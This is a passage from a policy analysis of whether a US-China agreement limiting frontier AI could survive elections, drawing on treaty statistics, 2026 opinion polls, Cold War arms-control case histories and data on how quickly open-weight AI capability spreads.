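Koremenos does not rerun Nyarko's analysis with planned duration included, so neither shows whether Senate-approved treaties outlast executive agreements with the same planned term. Her argument favours short, renewable terms for AI, where the future is very hard to predict. But each time a term expires, whoever is in office can let the treaty lapse by doing nothing. New START would have lapsed in 2021 if Joe Biden's inauguration had come a few weeks later.

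### Elections and the timing of commitments

Elections have a clearer effect on when governments commit. Cazals and Sauquet (2013, *When does cooperation win and why?*) used the exact dates of elections and ratifications to study when 98 countries ratified 48 global environmental treaties between 1976 and 1999. They expected leaders to postpone costly treaties until just after winning a new term. In the rich countries of the OECD, the ratification rate was 31% higher between six months and a year after an election than at other times. It was no higher in the first six months, which they attributed to new governments still getting organised.

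In developing countries, by contrast, the ratification rate rose by 36% in the six months before an election. Cazals and Sauquet argue that these treaties often gave poorer countries lighter duties and sometimes money or technology, so leaders could present ratification as an achievement.

The result for rich countries is the weaker of the two. The increase was statistically significant only when Cazals and Sauquet split the year after an election into halves, not when they treated it as a single period. They had a sensible reason for the split, and the pattern held when they changed which countries counted as democratic and which election mattered.

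Negotiations slow down before elections too. *Negotiating under Political Uncertainty* (Kleine and Minaudier, 2017) found that pending national elections significantly reduced the chance that European Union governments would reach agreement. The effect was strongest when the election was close and particularly pronounced in larger member states. This fits Melnick and Smith's model, which predicts that a foreign power will often wait to bargain with the winner. American presidential elections are close and the country is large, so on this evidence the chance of an AI agreement would shrink as November 2028 approaches, even if China found the terms acceptable.

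These delays help to explain why governments sign late. They tell us less about whether governments later leave.

### The Paris agreement and polarisation

The Paris climate agreement is the most obvious case of elections undoing a commitment. Barack Obama accepted it in September 2016. Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the US would leave, Joe Biden started the process of rejoining on his first day in office in 2021, and Trump ordered a second exit on his first day back in 2025. Biden also cancelled Trump's first withdrawal from the World Health Organization, and Trump later started a second.

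The agreement's exit clause slowed the first US withdrawal. No country could give notice until three years after the agreement took effect, and a withdrawal took effect a year after notice. The earliest possible exit was 4 November 2020, the day after the election Trump lost. The United States was outside the agreement for 107 days. By the second withdrawal the three-year wait had long passed, so leaving took only the one-year notice.

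A long notice period for withdrawal, like the one in the Paris climate agreement, would help an AI treaty less than it appears to. Trump said in 2017 that the United States would stop carrying out the Paris agreement immediately, so for more than three years the country remained a legal member without trying to meet its target. Other members lost little, because each country chose its own target and none had promised cuts on condition that America made them. Under an AI treaty, China's restraint would depend on American restraint, so a long notice period would protect China only if American companies still had to obey the limits after a president had decided to leave.

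These reversals might be a sign that the historical pattern no longer holds for the United States. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz argued in 2017 that partisan polarisation makes it harder to win bipartisan support for ambitious foreign policy, including treaties, and raises the risk of sharp swings when power changes hands. Leeds and Mattes also discuss polarisation as a possible threat to the stability they found. Before Trump's second term, Leeds said in *New Rice book*, Rice University's announcement of their study, that Brexit and Trump's changes to foreign policy might turn out to be exceptions.

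Some policies do survive a change of government. Trump's first administration stayed in New START, and Biden kept most of Trump's tariffs on Chinese goods, even though trade policy normally changes when a new coalition takes power. The Paris Agreement was also unusually vulnerable to a change of government, because Democrats and Republicans already disagreed about climate change and no Senate vote had tested whether any Republicans would support the agreement. But Senate approval does not guarantee that the United States will stay in a treaty. In January 2026 Trump ordered the country out of the 1992 UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved.

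Most American agreements probably still survive changes of government, but the ones the parties fight over probably do not. If so, an AI treaty's survival would depend heavily on whether the parties fought over it.

Reversals may also make other countries warier of the next agreement. Leeds points out that countries will cooperate with a partner only if they believe its next election will not end the cooperation. No other country followed the United States when it first left the Paris Agreement, and the members readmitted it as soon as it asked. But the agreement demands little, so readmitting a country carries little risk. To test how polarisation affects foreign opinion, the political scientist Rachel Myrick told some British adults about partisan division in the United States. Those who read about it thought worse of the relationship between the two countries, and it reduced their willingness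 to enter future partnerships more than it hurt their view of current security ties. A rival is unlikely to be more trusting than a close ally, though Myrick surveyed members of the public, and officials in Beijing have much more information.

### Whether voters reward or punish

Models in which voters discipline leaders depend on voters caring about broken agreements. Stephen Chaudoin tested this with a survey experiment on trade, in which some people learned that a policy would violate an international agreement. The information mattered mostly to people who had no strong opinion on trade, while the others judged the policy largely on its merits. Voters who already disliked an AI treaty's limits would therefore be unlikely to punish a president for leaving it.

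Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks studied the reverse case, a leader who makes peace with an adversary. In their survey experiments, American voters were more willing to back a conciliatory policy from a hawkish president than from a dovish one. They had more confidence in the policy and were more likely to see the hawk as a moderate. The hawk kept this advantage even when the effort failed. This suggests Trump could sign an AI agreement with China with less political damage than a Democrat could. It also complicates Melnick and Smith's prediction that a hawk who badly wants re-election will refuse a moderate deal.

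Public support for arms control can survive criticism. Researchers at the University of Maryland gave Americans arguments for and against a treaty that would ban lethal autonomous weapons and include an international agency to enforce the ban. Between 60% and 64% found the opposing arguments convincing, including the argument that enemies might gain an advantage by using such weapons, while between 74% and 81% found the supporting arguments convincing. After considering both sides, 74% favoured the treaty, with no significant difference between the parties. In a real campaign, though, the arguments would come from politicians whom voters already like or dislike, and nobody would ensure that each side got equal time.

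### Polls on an AI treaty

Americans support an international AI treaty by a wide margin when a pollster proposes one. *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, reports a February 2026 survey of 2,509 adults. When asked whether the United States should work with other nations to "create an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs", 77% said yes, including 82% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans. Further surveys in May and June covered 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts, and overall support ranged from 70% to 84%.

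In a poll taken three months after the national survey and described in Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), 1,002 registered voters had to choose between coordinating with other countries and acting independently. They split 51% to 49%. Six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate, and six in ten Republicans wanted to act alone. Republican support for working with other countries was close to 80% in the national survey and about 40% in this poll.

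The samples may account for some of this gap. The Maryland group recruited from online panels that people choose to join, while the Fox pollsters drew names at random from a voter file. The questions probably account for more. The Maryland question presented a treaty as a way to regulate AI, and voters in both parties like regulation. The word "independently" in the Fox question raises the issue of national sovereignty, on which they differ. The Maryland group also specialises in explaining proposals before asking about them. Opponents of a treaty would campaign in the language of the Fox question, so the 77% is better treated as a measure of support before anyone attacks the idea.

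Mentioning China has a similar effect. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, summarises a Politico poll from September in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults in the same month, found that most people wanted AI development to slow down, few wanted it to stop, and most thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. A verified treaty is meant to remove the trade-off in the Politico question, because China would slow down too. But people who want their own country to go faster than China may dislike equal limits even if both sides keep them.

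Support for domestic rules is less sensitive to wording. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* describes a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters that tested several framings. Under every framing, and across party, age and gender, voters wanted binding standards for advanced AI, human control and the ability to shut it down. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from late September, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. Foreign involvement does not always put people off. An October 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, found international scientific organisations among the top choices to decide how advanced AI should develop, while AI companies came fourth. The question did not mention China or a treaty's obligations.

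AI could still become a party issue. In an Associated Press-NORC poll described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about three quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, and Republicans cared more about competing with China. Yet few people thought either party was better at handling AI. The electoral motive for weak treaties in Battaglini and Harstad's model works only if voters already associate the parties with different positions. As long as they don't, a president gains less from signing a weak treaty and a successor gains less from leaving a strong one.

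## Case histories of arms control between great powers

Most of the agreements in treaty statistics dealt with routine matters, and few limited something that rivals badly wanted. A small number of arms-control cases, nearly all between great powers, provide better evidence about such limits. This section compares what made agreement possible, how the parties checked compliance, what tempted them to cheat, and whether a change of government ended the agreement. Governments signed or adopted all but one of the agreements below, so the cases probably make agreement look easier than it is.

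### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, Britain, the United States and Japan went on building battleships to keep up with each other. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that they stopped only once Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, half of them still under construction. Three months later the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty that fixed their battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75 and halted almost all new construction for ten years.

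Japan had asked for 70% of the American tonnage but accepted 60%. American codebreakers had read Tokyo's cables to its delegates, so Hughes knew that Japan would settle for less. In return for Japan's concession, the United States and Britain promised to build no new fortifications at several Pacific bases, including Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required each country to report the size of its new ships but provided for no inspectors. Ships were hard to hide, because a battleship took about three years to build in a shipyard that foreign naval attachés could watch, but a country could easily lie about a ship's weight. Japan and Italy both built cruisers above the limit of 10,000 tons, and Britain got proof about Italy only when a damaged Italian cruiser went into dry dock at Gibraltar in 1936. The treaty also limited the size of cruisers but not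 their number, so navies competed by building more of them until another treaty capped the number in 1930.

Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The decision came after naval officers who hated the ratio gained influence in Tokyo, not after an election. A group of younger officers had murdered the prime minister in 1932. Leeds and her colleagues found a similar pattern in alliances, where non-democracies were more likely to drop a commitment after the ruling coalition changed. The long notice period gave both Japan and the other navies time to prepare. Japanese designers began work in 1934 on the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the treaty's maximum size, and construction started in 1937.

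### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for controlling atomic energy to a United Nations commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of the work, from uranium mines to reactors. American advisers had concluded that inspections alone would not be enough, because the same plants could make fuel for power stations or material for bombs. A country that broke the rules would face punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had.

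The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order five days later. Every country would first ban and destroy its atomic weapons, then negotiate controls. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

Each proposal required the other side to take the risk first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and stopped its own research while the United States still had bombs, about nine of them in mid-1946. The Americans would still have known how to build more after destroying them. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have given up its only advantage with no way to detect a secret Soviet programme. Stalin had in fact ordered a secret crash programme in August 1945, and Soviet physicists started their first reactor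 five days before the commission voted.

The Baruch Plan resembles the AI case more closely than any later treaty does, because one country led in a technology that both thought decisive, and the other expected to catch up. Stafford and Trager's model may explain why the plan failed. In that model, a laggard stops its own research only if the leader shares enough knowledge to keep the laggard within reach of it. Baruch offered to share atomic knowledge in stages, but Moscow had no assurance that the last stage would ever come. Harry Truman and Stalin were in power throughout, so a change of government played no part.

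### The ABM Treaty

By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were both developing anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming warheads. Each side could overcome the other's defences by building more missiles, which usually cost less than the defences did. The American programme was also unpopular in Washington and survived a tied Senate vote in 1969. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in May 1972. It allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors each, and in 1974 they cut the limit to one site each.

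The two governments could agree on limits without agreeing on why they wanted them. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three reasons for arms control talks: to reduce weapons, to make war less likely by keeping the military balance stable, and to gain an advantage. It finds that Nixon's negotiators pursued all three at once.

Both countries used their own satellites to check compliance. This suited a treaty on missile defence, because the radars were as large as buildings and took years to construct. In 1983 the United States spotted a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty prohibited it. The Soviet government said that the radar tracked spacecraft, and admitted the violation only in 1989. The Americans stayed in the treaty throughout, though they too were tempted to escape its limits. Ronald Reagan announced a plan for nationwide missile defence in 1983, and his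 lawyers soon proposed a looser reading of the text.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty survived three changes of party in the White House, in 1977, 1981 and 1993. After the fourth, in 2001, George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal so that he could build defences against countries such as North Korea. Russia responded in June 2002 by abandoning START II, a treaty on multiple-warhead missiles that had never entered into force. The immediate damage was small, partly because Bush and Vladimir Putin had just signed a new treaty on warhead numbers, and partly because American defences could not stop Russia's large arsenal.

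### The Biological Weapons Convention

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development and possession of germ weapons. Agreement was easy because the leading powers did not openly claim to need them. Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, after advisers told him that such weapons were unreliable and that nuclear arms already deterred an attack. The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

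The Soviet Union signed and ratified the Biological Weapons Convention, then expanded its biological weapons programme. From the early 1970s it built a network of laboratories and factories, many of them ostensibly civilian, which employed tens of thousands of people at its height. Some who worked in the programme later said they had assumed the Americans were doing the same. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

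Here a change of government exposed the cheating, but the agreement is still in force. Negotiators later spent years drafting inspection rules. The Bush administration rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss determined cheats and put secrets at risk, including those of American companies. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between checking compliance and exposing secrets is hard to avoid in biology because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same equipment.

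The convention, which Baker and colleagues describe as "notoriously violated", is the clearest warning against signing an AI treaty before working out how to verify compliance.

### The INF Treaty

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile nuclear missile that could hit any capital in western Europe. The United States responded in 1983 by stationing its own missiles there, within minutes' flight of Soviet territory. Each side then had a weapon the other badly wanted removed. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in 1985 that nobody could win a nuclear war, and Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits that statement with preparing the ground for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Their Reykjavik summit the next year broke down over American missile defence. Gorbachev then dropped his demand that any deal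 on missiles also limit those defences, and the two men signed the treaty in December 1987.

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846. A complete ban is easier to check than a ceiling, because finding a single missile proves a breach. The parties still agreed to 13 years of inspections. American inspectors lived outside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived outside a private company's plant in Utah. Votkinsk also made a permitted long-range missile whose lower section closely resembled that of the banned SS-20, so the Americans installed an X-ray machine to look inside containers leaving the factory.

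Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and later dated the first tests to 2008. Even if inspections had continued, inspectors at the old sites might well have missed the tests. Russia denied the charge. It had also complained for years that the treaty bound only two countries while others, above all China, freely built the same missiles. Americans had begun to make the same complaint. In 2017 the American commander in the Pacific told Congress that about 95% of China's land-based missile force would violate the treaty if China belonged to it.

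Barack Obama accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty but kept the United States in it, and Donald Trump withdrew in August 2019. A different president might have kept trying to save the treaty, but it was already in deep trouble because Russia was breaking it and China was not bound by it.

### The Iran nuclear deal

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its production of enriched uranium. Iran wanted relief from sanctions, and the other countries wanted to prevent it from getting a nuclear weapon without going to war. Leicht calls the agreement exceedingly narrow, aimed at one risk from one country, and notes that China and Russia joined it even though the United States had led the effort.

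Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran could enrich uranium to 3.67%, enough for a power station, whereas weapons normally use about 90%. It could keep up to 300 kilograms of that material and had to send most of its existing stock abroad. American officials estimated that these limits lengthened the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency continuously monitored enrichment sites and repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits.

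Obama made the Iran nuclear deal as a political commitment, without asking the Senate to approve a treaty. Trump campaigned against it, partly because several limits expired after 10 or 15 years, and withdrew the United States in May 2018. The European parties tried to preserve the deal but could not protect companies that traded with Iran from American sanctions, so Iran lost most of what it had gained. Iran kept to the limits for about a year after the American withdrawal, then exceeded them step by step, enriching uranium to 60% in 2021. In June 2025 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites.

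Of these cases, the Iran deal best fits the explanation that agreements fail because governments change. It also shows that good verification cannot preserve an agreement that one side no longer wants.

### New START and what followed

New START ended less dramatically. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026). Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, saying he could not admit American inspectors while Washington was seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine. He promised to respect the numerical limits, so hostility over Ukraine ended verification before it ended the limits.

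*New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Trump at first called Russia's offer to keep New START's limits for another year a "good idea", but American officials wanted a treaty that also covered Russia's short-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. China's disarmament ambassador refused to take part and said the United States and Russia should cut their much larger arsenals first. After New START expired in February 2026, Russia said it would keep to the old limits for as long as the United States did.

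On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that the three leaders set out no steps towards limits. Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China joins any talks, which may matter more than the joint text. Daryl Kimball, the association's director, points out in its *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the three countries, with Britain and France, have had a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results.

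One proposal would avoid most of the obstacles. Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, suggests that the leaders of the United States, Russia and China each pledge to stay at or below New START's limit of 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. At the last data exchange, in 2022, the United States had 659 and Russia 540. Lewis puts China at about 492, or 642 if it loaded every launcher it has. No country would have to dismantle anything, and satellites can count missiles and bombers, so China would not have to admit inspectors.

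The warhead totals are much further apart. The United States had 3,748 in 2023, Russia has about 4,600, and China has more than 600 and is on course to pass 1,000 by 2030. A treaty that set equal warhead limits would require the United States and Russia to make huge cuts and all three countries to open sites to inspectors. Lewis accepts that his pledge would not stop China from adding warheads, but he wants it to allow time for talks.

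Other specialists would give up numerical limits on weapons before they gave up inspections. Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, wants a new treaty with Russia that focuses on inspections and sharing information, and warns that the agreements on chemical and biological weapons could be the next to collapse. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*, Russia and the United States still carry out several Cold War risk-reduction measures, including advance notice of missile launches. China gave voluntary notice of its long-range missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026.

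### What ended the agreements

| Case | What made agreement possible | How parties checked | What tempted them to cheat or leave | Did a change of government end it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922–1936 | Cost of the race; American offer to scrap ships | Attachés and published data | Heavier cruisers; Japan's wish for parity | Partly: naval hardliners gained influence in Tokyo |
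| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Nothing: each side wanted the other to move first | International ownership of atomic plants (proposed) | A bomb of one's own | No agreement to end |
| ABM Treaty, 1972–2002 | Defences were costly and easy to overwhelm | Satellites | Hopes for better defences | Yes, after surviving three changes of party |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972– | Leading powers said they did not need the weapons | No inspections | Easy concealment; suspicion of the other side | No: still in force |
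| INF Treaty, 1987–2019 | Each side wanted the other's missiles gone | Inspections until 2001, and satellites | Missiles of countries outside the treaty | Partly: Russian violations came first |
| Iran deal, 2015–2018 | Sanctions relief in return for limits | International inspectors | Dislike of the terms in Washington | Yes |
| New START, 2011–2026 | Surplus weapons; wish to keep inspections | Inspections until 2020, data and satellites | War in Ukraine; China's build-up | Partly: it had reached the end of its term |

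A change of government ended two of the six agreements outright and contributed to the end of three. Yet the ABM Treaty lasted 30 years, and the INF Treaty survived three changes of party in the White House before the United States withdrew after the fourth. In both cases the president who withdrew had a reason that his predecessors had also weighed, such as new missile threats or Russian cheating. The Iran deal had no such history when Trump withdrew, less than three years after the parties concluded it.

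Domestic opposition can also stop a government from ratifying a treaty it has signed. Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and was still president when the Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Ratification needed a two-thirds majority, so the treaty fell 19 votes short. Opponents doubted that monitors could detect very small explosions and thought the United States might need to test its ageing warheads. The treaty has never entered into force.

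Cheating seldom brought a quick response. The United States waited years for the Soviet Union to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar, and it stayed in the INF Treaty for five years after accusing Russia of violating it. These cases support Dodge and Hochberg's warning that detection does not guarantee a response. The delays did little harm, because a few banned missiles could not change the balance between two huge arsenals. A delay of a few months could do much more harm if a rival were secretly training a more capable AI.

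The agreements also made poor provision for their own end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed comparable treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found that none set conditions for ending once it had achieved its goal. Their exit terms mainly covered countries that wanted to leave early. Finke recommends that an AI treaty have a fixed first period, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume.

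The notice a country had to give before leaving was two years under the Washington treaty, six months under the ABM and INF treaties, and three months under New START. Finke suggests four months for an AI treaty, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. This period is meant for a case where a country outside the treaty suddenly acquires enough chips to compete. A member that left would already have data centres and could switch them to forbidden training much sooner.

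### Gray's thesis and the counter-examples

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control had never worked and never could, because it ignores the political reasons that countries arm. Bauer sums up Gray's paradox by saying that arms control is "impossible when needed and not necessary when possible". The United States, for example, wants no treaty to limit British or French nuclear weapons. On Gray's view, the rivals whose weapons it does fear want to change the balance of power, so they will refuse a fair deal or cheat on it.

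Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that China and Russia will not accept meaningful limits because both want to replace the American-led order and are building up their militaries to do so. He cites Soviet cheating and the Soviet Union's large expansion, after the ABM Treaty, of the missiles that could threaten American forces. The think tank NIPP (2026) adds that Washington protects agreements by playing down violations. The Krasnoyarsk radar and the slow response to the Soviet germ-weapons programme give that complaint some support.

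The Baruch Plan, which failed between emerging enemies, fits Gray's thesis well. So does the Washington treaty, which worked between recent allies and collapsed once Japan turned hostile. The ABM Treaty does not fit, because Nixon signed it in Moscow about two weeks after ordering the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, and the Cold War had almost two decades left. The INF Treaty followed an improvement in relations, but the two sides signed it while Soviet troops were fighting in Afghanistan. The Partial Test Ban Treaty came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis.

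Gray's defenders can answer that such agreements left out whatever mattered most. Trachtenberg's point about the Soviet build-up is an example, since the ABM Treaty did not limit offensive missiles. But this answer weakens Gray's thesis from a claim that treaties between rivals fail to a claim that rivals sign weak ones. It also does not fit the INF Treaty, under which the Soviet Union destroyed more than 1,800 missiles, many of them new.

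In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, the political scientist Robert Jervis describes the opposing theory, that the superpowers had major reasons to cooperate even in military policy, where their conflict seemed deepest. This went further than the view, which even hardened cold warriors accepted, that the two sides could negotiate about some things. If each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, both gain from making war by accident or panic less likely, and neither gains much from a few more missiles.

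Hostility alone also cannot explain why the Baruch Plan failed in 1946 and the ABM Treaty succeeded in 1972, because the United States and the Soviet Union were enemies in both years. By 1972 the Soviet Union had roughly matched the Americans in long-range missiles, and satellites let each side count the other's launch sites without permission. Relations had also improved somewhat, so Gray's explanation may account for part of the difference. If hostility is the obstacle to an AI treaty, the treaty has to wait for better relations between Washington and Beijing, but if the obstacles are unequal capabilities and poor verification, governments can work on them while they remain rivals.

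### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

#### Counting

Warheads were easier to limit than AI partly because governments could count the missiles and bombers that carried them. They rarely counted the warheads themselves. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), verification relied on physical measurements that trained experts could check. The paper finds no comparable way to detect harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens.

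Inspectors could count chips as they counted missile launchers, but the count would be a weaker limit, because a missile of a known type can carry only so many warheads, whereas better algorithms keep increasing what a chip can produce. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given capability every year, a fixed ceiling on the computation used in a training run would, after five years, allow models that would have needed 32 times as much at the start. Finke accepts that a ceiling on computation would slow AI progress without stopping it. A treaty could lower the ceiling each year, but the parties would then need a new agreement on how fast algorithms were improving.

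#### Civilian value

Warheads have no civilian use, but nuclear technology always did, as Baruch's advisers understood. The Iran deal could distinguish civilian from military use because uranium enrichment can be measured, and the 3.67% suitable for power stations is far below the roughly 90% used in bombs. Nobody has found a similar number that separates safe AI from dangerous AI.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are often identical, so monitoring one would expose the other. Nuclear technology, by contrast, has visible infrastructure in a narrow field. They propose that leading states and companies adopt standards that make military AI systems recognisable, for instance through distinct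 hardware, instead of limiting AI.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a similar lesson that one researcher draws from the INF Treaty. The X-ray machine at Votkinsk shows that good equipment can tell a banned object from a similar-looking permitted one, but the inspectors there knew what physical difference to look for. Marking military AI would also do little about dangers from a general-purpose model itself, such as loss of control.

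The Biological Weapons Convention is a closer precedent on this point because biology, like AI, has enormous civilian value and is done in ordinary-looking laboratories. Frontier AI requires large data centres, though, which should make it easier to monitor than a hidden biological weapons plant.

#### Few parties

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union held almost all the world's nuclear weapons, so they could make a useful treaty without anyone else. Frontier AI also has two leading countries. This is the strongest similarity between the two cases, but it may not last. Every new nuclear state has to produce or obtain its own plutonium or enriched uranium, whereas anyone who gets hold of a model's weights can copy them. Countries outside a treaty can also build what its parties have given up, as happened with the INF Treaty.

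Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in who controls them. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, stresses that governments built and guarded nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI and have profits to protect. The difference is smaller than it looks, because private contractors made American missiles, and Soviet inspectors spent 13 years outside one of their factories. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists the control of companies among the problems that nuclear and AI treaties share. It finds a bigger difference in how much governments cared, since they accepted intrusive checks on nuclear arms because they feared nuclear war, and in 2023 few governments feared AI as much.

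#### Large stocks

When the superpowers agreed limits, each already had far more weapons than it needed to destroy the other, so cheating would have gained either side little. Under New START, 100 hidden warheads would have added about 6% to a legal force of 1,550. By contrast, if the Baruch Plan had abolished all bombs, a country that hid ten would have had a monopoly.

There is no obvious point at which more AI capability stops being useful, so governments would always worry about a rival's secret progress. The form of a treaty could still reduce that worry. A strict ceiling on training runs resembles the Baruch Plan, because one secret run above it might produce the most capable model in the world. A limit on the total power of each side's data centres, like the one proposed on the Continuations blog, is closer to New START, because a country that hid an extra 5% would have only about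 5% more computing than allowed. Even that could matter if AI began to improve itself quickly.

Existing nuclear arsenals may also make an AI treaty safer. In the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe, James Fearon argues that very advanced AI would not let a country reliably destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike or block every missile fired in return. If he is right, a country that fell behind in AI could still deter an invasion, and restraining AI while a rival cheated would harm it but not destroy it. Models in which countries race out of fear would then overstate that harm. Karl Mueller, another contributor, cautions that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whatever it can do. Nuclear arsenals will therefore make restraint easier only if leaders in Washington and Beijing trust them to deter a rival with far better AI.

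## What AI offers smaller countries and which limits they accept

A treaty between the United States and China would achieve little if other countries could soon build what those two had given up, as some people expect. In NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, Sagar Vishnoi of Future Shift Labs says that AI breakthroughs spread far more quickly than they did a year ago, which he expects to lower the barriers for developers outside a handful of companies. On this view, AI gives a small state military, economic or cyber power that once required a large army, economy or population, so it will refuse limits on AI or stay outside them.

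Even if AI spreads, the argument holds only if a small state gains overall when its rivals have the same technology, and the proposed limits would take that gain away. The state must also value the gain more than the protection it would get from limits on others.

### How quickly capability spreads

Many capable models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best of these trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in early 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two Chinese models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, that gap was six to ten months.

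The computing power needed to reach a given capability is also falling. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. About six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's capability index after training with about 5.8 × 10^24 operations, roughly one eighty-sixth as many. Ten thousand H100 chips running at 40% of full speed could finish the Kimi run in about 17 days but would need about four years for the Grok run. The comparison overstates the gap, because the Kimi figure probably leaves out earlier experiments and anything Moonshot learned from other companies' models. Still, 10,000 H100s cost a few hundred million dollars, which many governments could afford.

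Using a released model is cheaper still. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on a set of hacking tests. On a narrower set of tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI paid $0.28 per task for DeepSeek and $12.50 for Claude. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, had used published Firefox security fixes to create working attacks on browsers that had not yet been updated, for about $1,000 per attack. A small intelligence agency or a criminal gang could easily pay that.

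The largest models are too big for most people to run. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, needs 64 or more specialised chips in the configuration described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The best model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points lower than the leader on a widely used index. But 64 chips cost a few million dollars, which is a barrier for hobbyists and small firms but hardly for a defence ministry.

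Estimates of the gap depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, which developers cannot study in advance. When Kimi K3 appeared, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the best American models in a test of front-end coding. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then found it well behind the newest American models at hacking.

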